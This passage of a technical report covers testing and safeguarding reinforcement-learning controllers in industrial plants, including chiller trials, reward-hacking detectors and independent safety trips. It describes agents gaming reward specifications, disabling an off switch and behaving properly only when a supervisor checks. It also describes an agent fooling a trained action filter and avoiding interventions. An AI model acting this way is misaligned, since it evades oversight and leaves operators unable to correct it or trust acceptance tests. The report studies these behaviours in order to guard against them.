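where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and $\alpha$ was set to 1. If the limit was 45 °F and the networks predicted 44.5 °F with a standard deviation of 0.8 °F, the total was 45.3 °F and BCOOLER rejected the command. From the remaining candidates it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement. In 5% of steps it tried a promising command about which the networks disagreed, to gather new data.

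The penalty makes BCOOLER less likely to choose a command just because the networks overestimate its benefits, much as DeepThermal reduced the reward for unfamiliar situations. But the penalty works only if the networks' predictions differ, and early versions of the networks all made the same mistake of ignoring the commands. The existing controls had issued many of the same commands throughout the records, so the networks could predict energy use well from the sensor readings alone.

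This did not show up in ordinary accuracy figures, so the team tested whether the predictions responded correctly to each command. They took a recorded moment, changed one command and compared the predicted effect with what experts and plant data led them to expect. At a cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW), for example, two chillers should use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they should use less.

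The team compiled a few dozen such relationships and used a combined score as the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they reduced the inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50 and gave related predictions their own sub-networks. They also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the existing controls had produced about ten times as much data. They accepted that overall prediction error sometimes rose. These tests can catch a model that, like the hotel simulator, ignores a command, but they change only one command at a time and cover only the relationships that someone thought to include.

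Defining the constraints took long discussions with Trane and the facility managers. A manager could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but could not list every rule in advance. The managers had never needed to, because the existing controls kept the plant in familiar conditions and the managers could judge anything unusual when it came up. BCOOLER needed mathematical limits beforehand, including for situations that had never occurred. Some of these limits depended on several sensor readings and on values the managers could change.

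The mistakes Luo and colleagues report were overly strict limits. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted command. At other times, the existing controls took actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited. Both problems are easy to notice, but a missing limit may go undetected until the controller does something a manager objects to. The test therefore has to include daily operation, with people who know the plant watching and able to switch the controller off.

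In the two three-month trials, BCOOLER and the existing controls ran on alternate days. The team left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The savings of about 9% and 13% come from measurements at the plants, so they cannot be an artefact of the networks' predictions. BCOOLER kept within its observation constraints about as often as the existing controls.

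Trane had tuned the existing controls before the trials, so savings at an average plant might be larger. But BCOOLER saved most in cool weather with light loads, and the trials took place between the hottest and coldest seasons. The three-month trials were too short to reveal slow wear. The team could not determine how much each safeguard helped, because testing versions without them would have taken too long.

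Few learned controllers reach a trial like this. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings used a real building.

### Automated detectors

Most of these tests need an engineer's judgement, so a program that could recognise gaming would save a lot of work. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* and evaluated them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The detectors found 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. They performed better than the detectors Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested in 2022, although the tasks were different.

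The accuracy of an alarm depends on how common hacking is. In the labelled set, 21.3% of episodes contained hacking, which implies false alarms in about 6% of the others. If only 10 in 1,000 episodes contained hacking, detectors with the same error rates would find about 8 of them and raise about 60 false alarms, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be wrong.

The detector for specification gaming compares the reward with the true objective, so someone has to define and measure that objective first. If the definition left out mechanical strain, the detector would have no basis for flagging the fusion controller. Another detector flags unusual sequences of actions, but it may not help if the policy has gamed the reward for most of its training and the behaviour looks normal.

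The test environments were also very different from industrial plants. They included Atari games, simulated robots, small grid worlds and tasks built to provoke hacking. Shihab and colleagues warn that results may be worse in real use.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop reward hacking during training. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their program predicts how the policy would develop with and without learning from it. The program discards the experience if learning from it would make the policy worse by the program's current estimate. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies performed about as well as ones trained on the true reward.

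The method needs some initial data without hacking, which a plant's existing controls could perhaps supply. But each robot task contained a deliberate flaw that added a bonus to the reward, so the reward jumped when the policy found the flaw. A policy that strains a coil or wears out a bearing may cause no such jump, and the program accepts experiences without checking them when their rewards are as expected.

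*EvilGenie* (2025) checks language models for reward hacking in programming tasks by hiding some tests from them, but models sometimes passed the hidden tests without solving the problem. A plant team can similarly keep some weeks of weather out of training and test the policy on them. That would expose a policy that works only in the weeks it trained on, but a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward would probably score well in the hidden weeks too.

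*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known loopholes into text games, so a program can detect with certainty when a model uses one. A plant team could borrow this idea to check its own test procedure. One engineer would add a flaw, such as the clipped temperature, to a copy of the simulator and train a policy in that copy. Colleagues who had not been told about the flaw would then try to find it.

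## Protections that do not depend on the policy

Testing can miss flaws in a policy, so a plant also needs protections that work even when the policy is wrong. These range from a line of code that rejects a setpoint to a relief valve that opens when pressure gets too high. They differ in what they measure and in who can change them.

### From software limits to relief valves

The surest way to prevent a harmful command is to disconnect the actuator from the policy, as the fusion team did with the coils that strained their machine. Brandner and Lucia's recipe policies used a milder version of this protection, leaving PID loops to control the reactor's temperature. If engineers remove an actuator only in software, the next version of the policy may command it again, whereas physically disconnecting the cable prevents this even after retraining.

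Range and rate limits leave the actuator in place but restrict the commands it can receive. A rate limit mainly delays extreme settings. The hotel controller's limiter allows a change of ten percentage points every five minutes, so a valve can still go from fully open to fully closed in 50 minutes.

Interlocks, like the chiller's check for water flow, block an action unless a condition is met. A relief valve opens when the pressure reaches a set value and needs no software.

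Safety instrumented systems act independently of the controller. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committees that write the standards for these systems, explains in a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis how two layers protect a fired heater. Fluid runs through tubes in a firebox, and if the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The ordinary control system first turns the burner down to a minimum flame. If the flow stays low, the safety system cuts off the fuel. Owners often delay that second step because restarting means purging and relighting the firebox, which takes time and can spoil the product.

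A relief valve is usually assumed to be more reliable than a protection in the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, an owner may assume that a control-system protection reduces risk tenfold at most. Marszal adds that it should probably not be counted at all when a failure of the same control loop caused the problem. A screening table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists assumed failure probabilities of one in 10 for a control-system protection and one in 100 for a relief valve. The figure for the valve applies only if it is adequately designed and regularly maintained. If a policy caused a faster runaway than the designers had planned for, the valve might be too small even if it opened on time.

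### What independence requires

IEC (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission, set out the rules for independence in the first edition of IEC 61511. A 2016 edition has replaced it, and BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the UK version. The 2003 text requires, among other things, that:

- the control system is separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system;
- a sensor or valve whose failure would both upset the process and disable the protection serves both systems only if an analysis finds the overall risk acceptable;
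- the plant, once in a safe state, normally stays there until a reset;
- operators normally have a manual stop, such as a button, that works without the safety system's logic.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) applies the separation of control and safety systems to the whole chain of sensors, logic, wiring, and the valves or breakers that act on the plant. It also warns that when one supplier builds both systems, the same team may engineer and maintain them, so owners need separate documents and preferably separate engineers. Similarly, if the people who wrote a learned controller's reward also choose the trip points, they may forget the same requirement in both.

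In the constructed reactor, the temperature takes about nine minutes to rise from 350 to 352 K after the policy cuts the cooling by 10%. A trip at 352 K that raises the cooling to 20% above normal can still stop the rise if it acts within about four minutes. If the trip shares the control system's temperature sensor, a faulty reading could make both respond wrongly. If it uses the same cooling valve, a jammed valve stops it from increasing the cooling. Giving the trip its own sensor and cooling line removes both weaknesses.

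The reset rule would also have ended the loop in which Huck and colleagues' virtual worker kept stopping and restarting a robot. The policy must not be able to control the reset.

### Why it matters who can reprogram a limit

A software limit lasts only until someone changes it. An engineer might widen a setpoint range for a test and forget to change it back, or a software update might restore the defaults. The 61508 Association notes that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems.

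To change a mechanical stop or a relief valve, someone has to go to the equipment. Engineers can reprogram most safety instrumented systems, but only through separate or restricted access. The IEC considers a safety function adequately independent of the ordinary functions if neither a failure of those functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function.

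A limit that is a trained model is even weaker. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained model that filtered its actions.

### How often a policy may set off the protection

IEC 61511 also doesn't allow anyone to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Kenexis says this is probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard, because engineers often think their control loops are more reliable than that.

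The estimated accident rate may be far too low for a policy that games its specification. Parts tend to fail at random, but the policy sends the same bad command whenever the same conditions return. Suppose the safety system fails to act one time in 100. If it has to act once every 11 years, an accident happens about once in 1,100 years. If the conditions recur every month, an accident happens about once in eight years. IEC requires the designers to state what they expect to set off the safety system and how often. For a learned controller, they can start with the number of trips in simulation, though a simulator flaw could hide some of them.

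### Which faults the layers would stop

| Fault | Would a temperature or pressure trip stop it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor runaway (constructed) | Yes, if it acts early enough | An independent trip, backed by a relief valve |
| Strained fusion coils (seen on equipment) | No, the plasma was stable | Disconnecting the coils, or limiting the force on them |
| Frequent compressor starts (anticipated only) | No | A timer that limits starts |
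| Overloaded power lines (seen in simulation) | No, but line protection disconnects the line, which may overload others | Checking line limits before sending the command |
| Hot water stored at 45 °C (constructed) | No | A minimum temperature, checked in several places |

Trips work best against the fast, violent failures that engineers already expect. Nearly all the recorded cases instead involve wear, discomfort, or a quantity that nobody measured. For these, a limit on the controller's commands is often the only protection that acts in time, and someone who knows the machine well has to set it.

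Setpoints that are individually permitted can also do harm in combination. On a humid day, for example, a policy might open the outdoor-air damper fully and let the chilled water warm to 52 °F. The owner allows both commands, and the rooms may stay within their temperature limits, but the warmer water removes less moisture from the air and mould may grow. For safety actions, IEC 61511 calls for a list of states that are safe individually but hazardous together. One of its examples is several relief valves discharging to the same flare at once. A reviewer could ask for a similar list for the policy's commands.

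### Training with the protection switched on

If a protective layer changes commands during training, the policy may learn to work around it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after command $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

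$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. The maximum covers every possible next command $a'$, including those the override would block. Q-learning therefore learns the policy that would be best if there were no override. Langlois and Everitt prove this for small problems, provided that training tries every command in every state often enough.

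They compared four algorithms. In one test, a supervisor could sometimes stop the agent from moving unless it first disabled its off switch.

| Algorithm | Next command it assumes | Response to overrides | Disabled the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, even if the override would block it | Ignores them | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one the policy asks for | Ignores them | No |
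| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually carried out | Avoids states where they will occur | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | None; it compares whole policies by total reward | Avoids them in any way that pays | Yes |

Another test resembles an acceptance test before a controller goes live. An agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first checked how it would behave in simulation, and aborted the real task if it would exploit the flaw there. In reality, the agent got 2 points for completing the task properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw, and it lost 3 if the supervisor aborted the task.

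Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in the reward everywhere and were caught. Empirical Sarsa learned to go to the simulation, where exploiting the flaw earned 1 point and nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found the highest-scoring policy, which behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm produced the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable because they make the flaw obvious. A plant team that repeatedly trains against its own acceptance test could likewise end up with a policy that passes the test but still has the fault.

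Ignoring overrides has a drawback too. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because these methods also ignored this change to the agent's actions. A plant policy trained in the same way might ignore that one of its commands causes a valve to stick.

Whether Q-learning adapts to an override depends on which command the training log records. Q-learning ignores the override when the log records the command that was carried out. If the log records the policy's original command instead, the override looks like part of the plant's behaviour, and Q-learning adapts to it. A reviewer should therefore ask which command the developers recorded. PPO and SAC, which trained many of the policies described earlier, were not among the four algorithms tested, so their response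 to overrides needs checking case by case.

### When an intervention ends the episode

Many simulators stop the episode when a protection acts. To isolate the effect of stopping, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, continued training a policy that could already land a simulated spacecraft with some success, with the penalty for interventions set to zero. The policy learned to avoid interventions when it should have stayed as it was, and its success rate collapsed.

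The cause is the way the algorithm values the last step. If an intervention ends the episode, the algorithm counts that step's reward $r$ and nothing after it. Suppose a plant earns 0.67 points per step with a discount factor of 0.98. A trip then lowers the score by about 33 points, the value of the lost future rewards, although nobody wrote a penalty. With negative rewards, a trip would raise the score instead, as the early blackouts did in the grid examples.

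Pronovost and colleagues recommend stopping the simulation but still counting the estimated value of the state it had reached, $r + \gamma V(s')$. The intervention then adds no hidden penalty, and designers can set any penalty explicitly. However, $V(s')$ may be a poor estimate, because training never includes what happens after that state.

A policy can avoid interventions without doing its task. When the supervisor intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground, a policy trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues got successful landings by also keeping the new policy close to the original one. A chiller policy rewarded only for avoiding trips might similarly learn to leave the chillers off.

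Late interventions make learning harder. Policies trained only to avoid interventions landed successfully 62% of the time with no delay, but only 1% of the time with a delay of 32 steps. The method that stayed close to the original policy succeeded about 99% of the time in both cases. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which uses simulated driving, warns that methods favouring states without interventions overestimate safety when the supervisor reacts late. Many plant trips also come late. In the reactor, a trip at 360 K would come more than 20 minutes after the command that caused it.

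### Simulating trips, penalising them or leaving them out

If developers leave a trip out of the simulator, the policy can earn rewards in conditions that would trip the real plant. Once connected, it may steer the plant toward those conditions and trip it repeatedly.

If the simulation includes the trip but lets the plant restart without a penalty, the policy may learn to use the protection as part of normal control. For example, it could run a fired heater with barely enough flow because the protection always cuts the burners to minimum flame when needed. The policy would earn a high reward, but the real protection would have to act much more often.

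A penalty discourages this, but the reward gained may outweigh a small penalty, and a very large one can make the policy overcautious. Hard overrides can also disrupt learning. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart while a safe controller took over near the limits. When the target conflicted with the safety rule, interventions fell at first, but then learning stalled and the interventions continued. Gradually blending the two controllers' commands worked better. This matters for plants because the cheapest operating point is often close to a limit.

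Human takeovers can also serve as a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an observer, such as an operator of data-centre cooling, who becomes more likely to stop the agent as its bad behaviour accumulates. The agent estimates from past stops what the observer dislikes, which could capture wishes that nobody wrote down. However, the agent could also learn how much operators will tolerate before they step in, and it cannot learn from these stops about strain that the operators do not see.

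The most defensible choice is probably to simulate each trip with its real consequences, including downtime and the cost of restarting, and to count trips separately from the reward. The reviewer can then run the finished policy with the trips disabled, much as Pronovost and colleagues evaluated their policies with and without interventions. If the simulated plant then gets into danger, the policy has been relying on the trips.

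### What official guidance asks for

CISA and its partner agencies, in their principles of December 2025, advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. That is feasible for a chiller policy, but the fusion controller acts too fast for it. They also ask owners to:

- consider first whether an established technology would meet the need;
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional or manual control;
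- plan how to bypass or replace the AI system, and add its failures to existing safety procedures;
- require vendors to report signs that a system can take inappropriate actions, and keep control over switching AI features off.

The reporting duty could matter most for specification gaming, because one vendor may have installed the same policy at many sites. The fallback thresholds would help less, since a policy like the fusion controller can meet its targets without ever crossing a threshold. The principles are voluntary, and they state that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing rather than industrial equipment.

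Standards bodies are working on that gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A specification that sets requirements, TS 22440, is to follow. According to BSI, industries find it hard to adopt safety-critical AI because the general functional-safety standards do not fully cover it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the first part of TS 22440, also lists conventional safety functions around an AI system. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period in April 2026.

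The gap is narrower for a plant that keeps AI out of its safety system. IEC 61511 can treat a learned controller as one more possible cause of a dangerous condition, and a conventional trip does not depend on how the controller was trained. However, the standard's usual figures offer little help in estimating how often the controller will cause such a condition.
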